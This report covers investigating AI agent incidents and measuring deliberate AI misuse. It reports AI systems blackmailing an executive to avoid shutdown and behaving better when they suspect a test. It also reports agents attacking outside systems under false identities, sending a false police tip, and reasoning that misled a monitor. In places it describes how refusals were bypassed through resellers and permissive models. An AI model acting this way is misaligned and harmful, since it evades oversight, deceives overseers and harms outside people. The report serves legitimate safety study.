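Models sometimes behave better when they suspect they are being tested. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It blackmailed him in about 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was in an evaluation. The runs were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the model's belief may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a tester with an unconvincing scenario could easily get a reassuring result that does not hold outside the test.

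In 2026 the more pressing problem was models that used the possibility of a test as an excuse. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that a model could solve only by attacking someone outside the exercise's scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. With a real target, they might notice the difference, or they might mistake it for a simulated one and take the same action. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disagree about why newer models behave better. The two explanations are improved training and the models' ability to detect evaluations. Only the first gives much reason to expect the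 improvement to carry over to ordinary use.

A model's claim to be in a simulation is weak evidence of why it acted as it did. AISI later investigated Mythos 5, the agent that had used false identities in AISI's July tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

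Anthropic replayed the same incident from a point just before the attack. Mythos 5 went ahead in 83% of replays, while Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, gives a range of 0–13% for three other models. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the rate for Mythos 5 fell to 13% when researchers edited its notes to warn that its actions could harm real people. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when it had explicit evidence that the people were real. A tester who tried warnings only before the attack would have concluded that the model usually heeded them.

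Anthropic trusted its models' explanations too readily. In July it said the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of an exercise. In September it withdrew that claim and said it should not have relied only on the models' statements. Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of the company's automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions with access to the reasoning and about 50% without it.

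Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful conduct in a simulation as evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model says that nothing in the simulation is real. Doing so may overstate the danger from a model that can reliably tell a simulation from the real world. Mythos 5 could not do this reliably, so following the recommendation seems safer for now.

### A known goal and an unknown route

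An amateur playing chess against a much stronger program can be confident that the program will win but cannot predict its moves, because anyone who could predict them could play as well as the program. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. As a problem-solver becomes more capable than its observer, the observer can become more confident about the outcome and less confident about the steps leading to it.

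The agents at AISI fit this description fairly well. Their goal was clear because their operators had told them to solve a hacking challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the deception to the agents' persistence in pursuing that goal, and notes that agents explore routes their operators did not intend. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. Writing a test for that in advance would have been hard.

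Vingean uncertainty excuses less than it might appear to. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the models mostly got in through ordinary weaknesses, such as poor passwords, that any competent security tester would have thought of. Even without predicting the exact route, an operator could have foreseen that an agent with internet access might use it against outsiders. An operator can also prohibit categories of conduct without being able to list every act within them, but AISI acknowledges that it had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only in permitted ways.

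### How many clean tests are enough

Even if a model behaves naturally during testing, it may do something so rarely that the tests miss it. For example, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet, and found six, or one in 23,501, in which a model broke into an outside organisation's systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). These six runs count as three incidents because four of them attacked the same company.

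Suppose that each run independently has a probability p of showing the behaviour. The probability that n tests all miss it is

(1 − p)^n

If the behaviour has a 1 in 23,501 chance of occurring in each run, a thousand tests will miss it about 96% of the time. A million runs would still produce about 43 cases on average. A developer would need about 70,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

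The same formula gives an upper bound on p when n tests produce no cases. The usual bound is the value of p at which that result would have only a 5% chance of occurring, found by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is close to 3/n. After a thousand tests with no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million runs.

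This rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the situations in which people will use the model. Both assumptions are doubtful for agents. The chance of a break-in varied greatly between situations, and Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of replays from one point. A behaviour that occurs once in 23,500 runs on average may be almost impossible in most situations and likely in a few. If the tests leave out those few, running more of the same tests won't help.

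Jones and colleagues (2025) use this variation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it will produce a given behaviour, rather than only counting failures. Most of these probabilities are tiny, so the method concentrates on the largest ones. They found that the largest probability rises in a regular pattern as the number of queries grows, and they extended that pattern to forecast behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The behaviours included helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power.

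Suppose a developer tries 1,000 queries once each and sees no failure. On its own, that result supports only an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. If the developer also estimates that the worst query has a 1-in-500 chance of causing a failure and the tenth worst a 1-in-5,000 chance, it can roughly estimate how likely the worst of a million queries would be to cause one.

Someone still has to name the behaviour before the method can be used, and the forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the test queries match those that users will send. The method is also harder to apply to an agent's long run than to a single query. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, during which the model kept creating new situations for itself.

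### The record of uninstructed actions in 2026

Anthropic disclosed three break-ins on July 30, a fourth on September 9 and a set of milder cases on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). AISI disclosed an incident of its own. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026) and The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* (2026) add details to Anthropic's October disclosure.

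| Uninstructed action | Conditions | Known harm | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models broke into outside organisations in four incidents. | These were hacking tests without the usual product safeguards. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. | Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems. | Up to about three months for the first three incidents, and about seven months for the fourth |
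| Agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of AISI's 122 runs. | These were hacking tests in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off filters against misuse. | AISI found no resulting real-world harm. | Up to three days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved killing. | This was an automated test. The instructions forbade creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid all forms. | Police received a false claim to have seen someone matching a description. | About two months |
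| Anthropic's agents sent 20 visa applications to the US State Department. | Anthropic described such cases as arising in evaluations and internal use. | All 20 were incomplete, and the department did not consider them. | Anthropic found the cases in late September. |

Anthropic found the first three break-ins only because OpenAI had disclosed its own on July 21. It began its review two days later and had identified all three by July 24. The two victims it could reach at the time had not noticed anything. The review had missed some transcripts, and in August, while preparing material for METR, staff found a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That model never described its surroundings as a simulation. According to SecurityWeek, it treated the systems it attacked as part of the approved exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and considered that they might belong to somebody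 else in only 1%. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of July 28, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. The harm might have been worse if a human maintainer had been less careful.

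The delay was longer for the police tip, which seems a much simpler act. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted it on July 18, and Anthropic told the police in the week of October 9. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic said the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. That comparison is probably fair overall, but a false lead in a homicide case could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

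OpenAI's agents also interacted with US government websites in ways the company did not expect. The Insider names the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It also reports that Transluce, a research laboratory, recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the Department of Education's site by agents presumably linked to OpenAI. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), dated the probing to the summer. OpenAI disclosed it weeks or months later, in late September.

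METR keeps a broader catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. The catalogue helps investigators find precedents, but it does not count the runs without incidents, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from it.

### Why the rates cannot be compared or applied to products

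Anthropic's figure was one run in 23,501, while AISI's figure for Mythos 5 alone was 9 runs in 43, almost 5,000 times higher. The difference is very weak evidence of how dangerous the models are, because the tests were so different. Anthropic counted runs from many kinds of test, and in most of them a model may have had no reason to interact with an outside system. AISI's runs all used one of two versions of the same kind of challenge, with internet access deliberately left open. In some of them, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without exceeding the task's scope.

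Anthropic's rate varies enormously with what is counted and what it is divided by. Counting incidents instead of runs gives one in about 47,000 for the July review. Dividing all seven affected runs by the 481 million transcripts in the later search gives one in 69 million, but that search included a huge number of transcripts from work unrelated to hacking. BTW Media raises the same problem with the original 141,006, which was the scope of a review and not a sample designed to measure a failure rate.

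Another problem with AISI's total is that its runs were not independent. One agent left behind public messages and working accounts that later agents found and used, so a single bad run could make others more likely. The total also combines very different models. Apart from the nine Mythos 5 runs, the only affected run was one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had none in 44, but the rule of three still gives an upper bound of about 7% on their rate, and that assumes the five models are similar enough to count together.

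Ordinary products also have safeguards that these tests lacked. Anthropic ran the transcripts of its first three break-ins through the filters it uses to block hacking in its public models, and the filters would have stopped all three. A separate safeguard in its coding product would probably have stopped two of them. Applying AISI's 8% to a customer's coding assistant would therefore be a serious mistake.

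The rate in ordinary products may not be zero. Anthropic's tests of sandbox escape used everyday software work, and there is no obvious reason its hacking filters would stop a model from filling in a form. To estimate the rate for a product, a developer would need to count uninstructed actions among a known number of real tasks, with the product's normal safeguards switched on.

### What the developers had reason to expect

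Before July, Anthropic and AISI had some warning of the kind of behaviour that followed, but neither expected it to be so severe. Anthropic had already reported milder recklessness in its models, including Mythos Preview's searches for users' credentials. Its pre-release tests did not reveal that Mythos 5 would go further. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

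One decision in training Mythos 5 is harder to excuse. Anthropic trained two versions, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for respecting limits, such as accepting failure when a task was impossible. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found that version more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now considers removing the exercises a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. At the time, the evidence was weak in both directions. An investigator could reasonably say that Anthropic had a warning without saying that it foresaw an attack on strangers.

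AISI had considered the risk of giving agents internet access and judged it acceptable for earlier, less capable models. It says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. AISI had therefore identified the risk, but its estimate of it was out of date.

Anthropic now tests its models on a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, and AISI is adding live monitoring. If the same thing happens again, an investigator should ask for the results of those tests, how many runs they included, and how often the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

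## Measuring how much harm is deliberate

Faster AI progress can lead to more deliberate harm without making anybody more malicious. Someone who already wants to steal from a bank's customers may be able to use a new model for the part of the job they never learned. To find out how often this happens, investigators rely on developers' reports about banned users, police statistics, experiments and incident databases. These sources measure different things, and none of them gives the share of AI harm that is deliberate.

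### What misuse requires

Someone can misuse AI successfully only if they have a motive, access to a capable model, and whatever skill, money and equipment the model doesn't supply. The target's defences also have to fail.

The effects of these conditions multiply. Suppose 10,000 people want to break into company networks and can all get hold of a model, but only 1%, or 100 people, have the other skills they need. If a better model raises the share to 5%, there are 500 capable attackers, even though no more people want to attack. If defenders use the same model to fix their systems and halve the attackers' success rate, successful attacks rise by a factor of 2.5 instead of five.

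Progress changes skill and cost most directly. The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance* (2026) describes a group in Yemen that, according to Anthropic, used Claude Code in place of guidance and control engineers when writing software for a rocket. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in an interview reported in Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* (2026) that models a year earlier would not have been as good at such work. The group test-fired the rocket, but the test appears to have failed. A missile programme also needs hardware and a way to learn from failed launches, which a language model can't supply.

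AI progress can make an existing motive worth acting on, but it does not give anyone a new one. If a scam becomes cheaper to run, it pays off with fewer victims, so people who used to think it wasn't worth the trouble may try it.

Motive is also the hardest condition to observe. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* (2026) describes five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September. In one, Claude's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application to study mutations that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The application described civilian researchers but named a military institute as the host. Such research can also help develop vaccines, and Anthropic acknowledged it could not know the purpose. It withheld the scientists' names partly because they may not have intended harm. Counting all five cases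 as malicious would therefore assume an intent that Anthropic could not establish.

### Access and the open-model lag

The best closed models run on their developers' servers, where the developers can refuse requests and ban users. The developer of an open model lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that training produces, and cannot take them back. Open models have tended to lag the best closed ones by some months, so a developer that restricts a dangerous skill in a closed model usually only delays its spread.

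If open models trail closed ones by L days and the time horizon doubles every d days, the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as the best open one can. With an illustrative lag of 180 days, that factor is 1.8 if the horizon doubles every 207 days and 4.1 if it doubles every 89 days. Faster progress therefore leaves open models further behind, but it also makes them improve faster, by a factor of 17 in a year instead of 3.4. People who want to misuse them still get each new skill only 180 days after closed models have it.

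Attackers don't necessarily want the most capable model. On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free tool that directs AI agents through the steps of a network intrusion. Its developer published it in July for authorised security testing. ARTEX has no model of its own and can connect to Claude, GPT or several Chinese models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the FBI found that attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, which were capable enough, cheap, and showed no visible guardrails when the user described the work as security testing. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate.

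People can also get around the access limits on closed models. The chikungunya request reached Claude through a reseller that served dozens of researchers in a country where Anthropic does not offer its models. When Claude refused a prompt, the reseller's system automatically sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but Hindustan Times reports that the operator returned within days under new identities. Other people steal access. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), Amazon found ARTEX agents searching for the keys that customers use to pay for AI models, then using the stolen keys to pay for more searching. Google also found criminals selling Xanthorox as an independent model, although it relied partly on commercial models whose safeguards the sellers had bypassed.

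Competitors may be shortening the lag through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. Anthropic says it stopped such efforts by seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Süddeutsche Zeitung reports that Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts between May and July 2026. Anthropic competes with these companies, so its account needs independent confirmation. If the account is right, restricting a model to paying customers may protect its skills for less time than developers hope.

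### What developers and police have found

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish threat reports about attackers they have caught. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has some of the most detailed figures. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gives each a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

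Some evidence suggests that AI has lowered the skill an attacker needs. In the second half of the period, more people with low or moderate skill asked for help with live operations inside a network they had already entered. An attacker's technical skill also correlated only weakly, at 0.28, with the rest of the risk score. Most accounts still used Claude mainly to prepare for attacks. About 67% used it to write malicious software, while 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

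The rise in scores has other possible explanations. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic may have become better at detecting serious attackers. They also studied only the banned accounts for which they had enough detail, and those may not resemble the rest. The score adds up the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, but it doesn't measure malice, so an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a working attack tool can score well above zero. That is sensible for deciding whom to investigate first, but average scores can rise simply because the model has become more helpful.

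Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance, fraud and influence campaigns. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. Apart from one case of distillation, none involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. That is fewer cases than we would expect if misuse simply followed capability. Anthropic's restrictions may have worked, attackers may not have had access to the models for long enough, or the people who misused them may have been better at hiding it.

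Google's descriptions became more alarming over time. In an earlier threat report, it wrote that attackers were only "beginning to show interest" in building agents to help develop malicious software. By November 2026, it wrote that attackers were increasingly using agents to identify the flaw a security patch repaired, then attacking organisations that had not yet installed the patch. The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) quotes the passage. The change is probably real, but neither description gives the number of attackers.

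The security company CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks in 2025 by adversaries that use AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Attacks Skirt Corporate Defenses With AI, Cloud Intrusions*. This figure doesn't establish that AI led to more attacks, because the count could also rise when existing attackers adopt AI. If a gang that carries out 100 attacks a year starts using a chatbot to write its emails, all 100 could enter the count without the gang attacking anyone new, depending on how CrowdStrike assigns attackers to the category. CrowdStrike itself found that AI mostly improved existing methods.

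The FBI's ARTEX alert is stronger evidence of actual harm. Attackers used ARTEX to steal personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and the FBI says people with minimal technical expertise can run several intrusions at once. International Business Times UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) adds that researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, but it notes that this count does not show how many belonged to criminals.

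None of this shows how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. Measuring that requires comparing people who have AI with similar people who do not.

### What a laboratory trial found

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models' safety filters were off, and the people judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

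The main measure was whether participants completed three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI found it less useful as the weeks passed. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that a novice would struggle to catch.

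This is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models let almost any novice do advanced virology, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. The team planned the trial expecting about 19% of people without AI and 40% of people with it to finish. So few finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Other results pointed to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the team tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. Their 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling remained plausible.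 They decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it less reliable than the planned comparison.

The trial can't show what later models would do. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only four days before the trial ended. Later models may make fewer of the mistakes that held people back, and software built around a model could guide a novice more closely than a chat window does. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk.

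The trial also tested the wrong people for some threats. Anthropic's biology cases involved working scientists, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports the company's view that its 2025 models, including Opus 4, were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. Anthropic says it can no longer be sure of that for its current models. On the other hand, the trial gave every participant an equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

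Hong and colleagues observed that researchers had rarely checked whether high benchmark scores lead to better work in a physical laboratory, citing the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review, among other sources. Judging by their trial, such scores seem a poor measure of how much misuse to expect, at least from novices.

### How incident databases code intent

Incident databases cover a much wider range of harm than any trial, but their categories don't always separate deliberate harm from accidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks, includes a scheme that does. It classifies each risk by whether a person or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would count as an unintended harm caused by an AI, although "after deployment" fits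 an internal test poorly. Because the scheme records cause and intent separately, a coder could also mark an AI as the cause of an intended harm, which is a much bigger claim. The catalogue lists risks that people have written about, so the share marked as intentional reflects what worries researchers and doesn't measure how often deliberate harm happens.

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, mostly backed by news stories, and editors review them. By November 2025 it held 1,256 incidents. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) used it to study incidents at work. They attributed 83% of them to a mismatch between the system and what workers wanted, such as an imaginative system where a lawyer needed a practical one. They did not ask whether anyone meant harm, so the figure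 does not show how many incidents were accidental.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that groups news reports about AI into events. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, whether or not anybody intended it. Its harm categories, such as physical, psychological and economic, describe the damage but not its cause. One entry, OECD's *Agentic AI Drives Surge in Global Cybercrime, Identity Theft, and Ransomware* (2026), is based on a security company's report of a 1,500% surge in AI-enabled cybercrime. The monitor counts the whole trend as a single event, and the entry's summary was written by AI.

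In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined these two databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. After removing duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. They used Claude models, following written rules, to classify each incident by the MIT repository's risk types. On a sample of 100 incidents, the models' labels agreed closely with a human coder's. "Malicious actors and misuse" accounted for 43% of all incidents, and "AI system safety, failures and limitations" for 13%.

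The first rule for difficult cases is to classify an incident by who drove the harm. It counts as misuse if a person deliberately used AI to cause the harm, but goes in another category if the system failed by itself. The full set of rules gives some less obvious results.

| Case | Category under the rules | Included in the 43%? |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster uses a deepfake to cheat a particular victim. | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Yes |
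| A political campaign spreads a fabricated video. | Disinformation and influence at scale | Yes |
| A fabricated political video spreads, and nobody identifies who made it. | False or misleading information | No |
| Hackers persuade Meta's AI support assistant to reset Instagram passwords. | Security vulnerabilities of AI systems | No |
| An agent pursues an objective against its operator's intent. | AI pursuing its own goals | No |

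The hackers who deceived Meta's assistant acted on purpose, but their attack falls outside the misuse category. The unidentified video-maker may also have acted on purpose. The 43% figure could therefore understate the share of recorded incidents that were deliberate.

The rules also include a separate question about misuse, on whether someone used the system against its provider's intended purpose. That would cover the attack on Meta's assistant but not an app sold to make fake nude images of real people, because anybody who harms someone with the app is using it as the provider intended. An investigator who wants to count every intentional misuse needs to check both questions and still read the unclear cases. The coders also had to leave aside whether a misuse was reasonably foreseeable, which is a legal question under the rules.

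### Why the share falls from 43% to 8%

Allmendinger and colleagues mainly wanted to compare incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors. They needed incidents involving a company that files reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and reports from both before and after the incident. Only 1,901 incidents qualified. Misuse made up 8% of these, and system failures and limitations made up 30%.

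Misuse makes up a smaller share of the sample because the sample excludes most misuse incidents, not because misuse became rarer. In 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents, the records named no organisation as the system's provider or deployer, since a victim of a deepfake scam, for example, seldom knows which tool the scammer used. The sample leaves out these incidents, and it also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. About 4% of misuse incidents remained, compared with nearly half of system-failure incidents, which usually involve a recognisable product.

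The 8% reflects the selection, so it doesn't measure the share of AI harm that is deliberate. The 43% describes the databases better, but they have their own selection problems.

### Who notices, and who reports

All three databases depend heavily on the press. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases miss unreported incidents and contain too many involving large companies in English-speaking countries. Journalists also tend to prefer scandals to routine failures, which probably favours cases with a culprit. The databases normally count a continuous episode as one incident, so a fraud with thousands of victims can count the same as a single offensive reply from a chatbot. The share of incidents that are deliberate may therefore be very different from the share of damage that is deliberate.

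News reports can also exaggerate an incident. The FBI alert described an attack on customers of ConnectWise, a company that provides cloud backups. Infosecurity Magazine and The Vanguard USA reported that the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customers' systems, while International Business Times UK and NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) reported that they tried to sign in to them. An FBI post quoted by The Blaze also refers to attempts, so the reports of attempted sign-ins are probably right. A database based on the reports of successful access would include thousands of unconfirmed break-ins.

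Developers see only what happens on their own services. If Anthropic bans a criminal who then downloads an open model, its count of active attackers goes down while the crime continues. But when a model does something harmful without being told to, outsiders often learn of it only if the developer discloses it, as Anthropic did with the break-ins.

Victims of fraud may not know that AI was involved. The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Investment scams cost victims $8.6 billion that year, and the FBI attributed $632 million of that, or about 7%, to fraud using AI. The FBI says its figures could be too low, and some victims surely can't recognise AI. iTnews infers from the small share that most can't, but the share may be small because most of the scammers didn't use AI.

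### What a rise in incidents can mean

A missing total causes the most trouble. None of these sources gives the number of times people used AI, with or without harm. If U is the number of users, m the share who misuse AI in a year and r the share of misuses that somebody reports, the number of reported incidents is

R = U × m × r

This assumes that each person who misuses AI causes one incident. Suppose reports rise from 100 in the first year to 200 in the second. The hypothetical figures below show four ways this could happen.

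| | Users | Misuses per 100,000 users | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 1 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year, more use | 200 million | 1 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year, more reporting | 100 million | 1 | 20% | 200 |
| Second year, more misuse per user | 100 million | 2 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year, a mixture | 160 million | 0.83 | 15% | 200 |

In the last row, the average user is less likely to misuse AI than before, but reports still double. Whether users have become more malicious matters less to victims than to policymakers, because doubled use harms twice as many people even if users are no more malicious. If only reporting has doubled, no more people suffer than before. Even a real rise in misuse per user doesn't have to mean more malice, because a better model may have let people act on motives they already had.

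Uneven reporting distorts the deliberate share in the same way. Suppose AI is involved in 1,000 deliberate harms and 4,000 accidents in a year, so 20% of the harms are deliberate. If the press reports 10% of the deliberate harms and 2% of the accidents, a database will contain 100 deliberate harms and 80 accidents, and its deliberate share will be 56%. If developers then begin to disclose accidents, and 10% of them become public, the database will contain 400 accidents and the deliberate share will fall to 20%, even though the actual number of each kind of harm has not changed.

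Developers could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing how many accounts and agent runs they checked, how they chose them, and how many cases of each kind of harm they found. Until they do, a trend in misuse is more convincing if it also appears in a source that misses different cases, such as bank losses or hospital records.

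## Establishing whether a person directed the act

Classifying a harm as deliberate or accidental requires first working out whether a person directed it. Three US agencies published a test for this on 16 October 2026, in voluntary guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. They were NIST, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, and the National Security Agency (NSA).

The document calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, his order applies it to the same technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence. An "SI control incident" therefore doesn't have to involve a superhuman system.

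### What counts as instructed

A control incident occurs when an agent takes a significant action that nobody directed and that breaches a limit set by the operator. The limit may be a policy, a control or a security measure, explicit or implicit, but it must be meant to define the task or keep humans in charge. The incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

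An act is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. Acts caused by prompt injection count as instructed, as do those caused by a backdoor that someone deliberately put into the model. An act can therefore be instructed even if the operator never wanted it. For example, if a thief hides instructions in a web page that cause a company's shopping agent to send him the company's card details, the act is instructed, although the company is the victim.

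The test applies to the action, not the task as a whole. An operator who tells an agent to solve a hacking challenge has directed it to attack the challenge, but not a stranger's server.

The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's systems without anyone directing it to. But an agent can also cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving a robot arm when it shouldn't.

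Some cases are still hard to classify. Suppose an agent reads an outdated manual containing an instruction for administrators to delete old accounts, and it deletes a customer's account. The manual's author was neither the operator nor an adversary, so the deletion seems uninstructed, even though the agent was following a written instruction.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) treats the hijacking of an agent by a web page as unintentional harm, because the agent's operator meant no harm. The US agencies would call the same act instructed. Either definition is defensible, but an investigator can't add together counts based on the two.

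### Preserving the records

The most urgent job is to secure records that the agent could not have altered. An agent with command-line access may be able to delete its logs or write misleading ones, so the agencies want operators to keep agents away from monitoring systems. According to National Law Review's summary of the guidance, operators should keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs of an agent's steps, tool calls and reasoning. After an incident, they should also preserve the model's weights, its environment, the network logs and records of any actions the controls rejected.

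Rejected actions are particularly useful evidence of whether a person directed the act. If an agent tried a blocked command five times before finding another way in, the operator had at least set a limit. If the log shows that someone removed the block an hour before the act, the investigator needs to talk to that person.

The same guidance advises responders to rebuild compromised environments, which can destroy this evidence, so they need to copy the old environment first.

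Records also expire. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) noted that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing unless the law required it. Anthropic took months to notice some of its own incidents in 2026. It still had the transcripts of those runs, but a customer's logs might have been deleted by then. The paper suggests keeping logs longer when the stakes are higher, such as when an agent can spend a user's money.

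Rerunning the agent is a poor substitute for a missing log. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. An investigator who reruns the agent with the same model version, settings and inputs can find out how often it acts in a certain way. That helps explain an incident, but it does not establish what happened.

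### Recovering what the agent was told and read

The next step is to reconstruct everything that went into the agent. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an incident into three kinds. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors include the agent's task, tools and available information. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent noticed, understood or acted on that information, although the term does not imply that it thinks like a person.

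An incident usually has more than one kind of cause, and the evidence for each kind is in different records. The following records are the most useful for establishing whether a person directed the act.

| Question | Records | How they can mislead |
|---|---|---|
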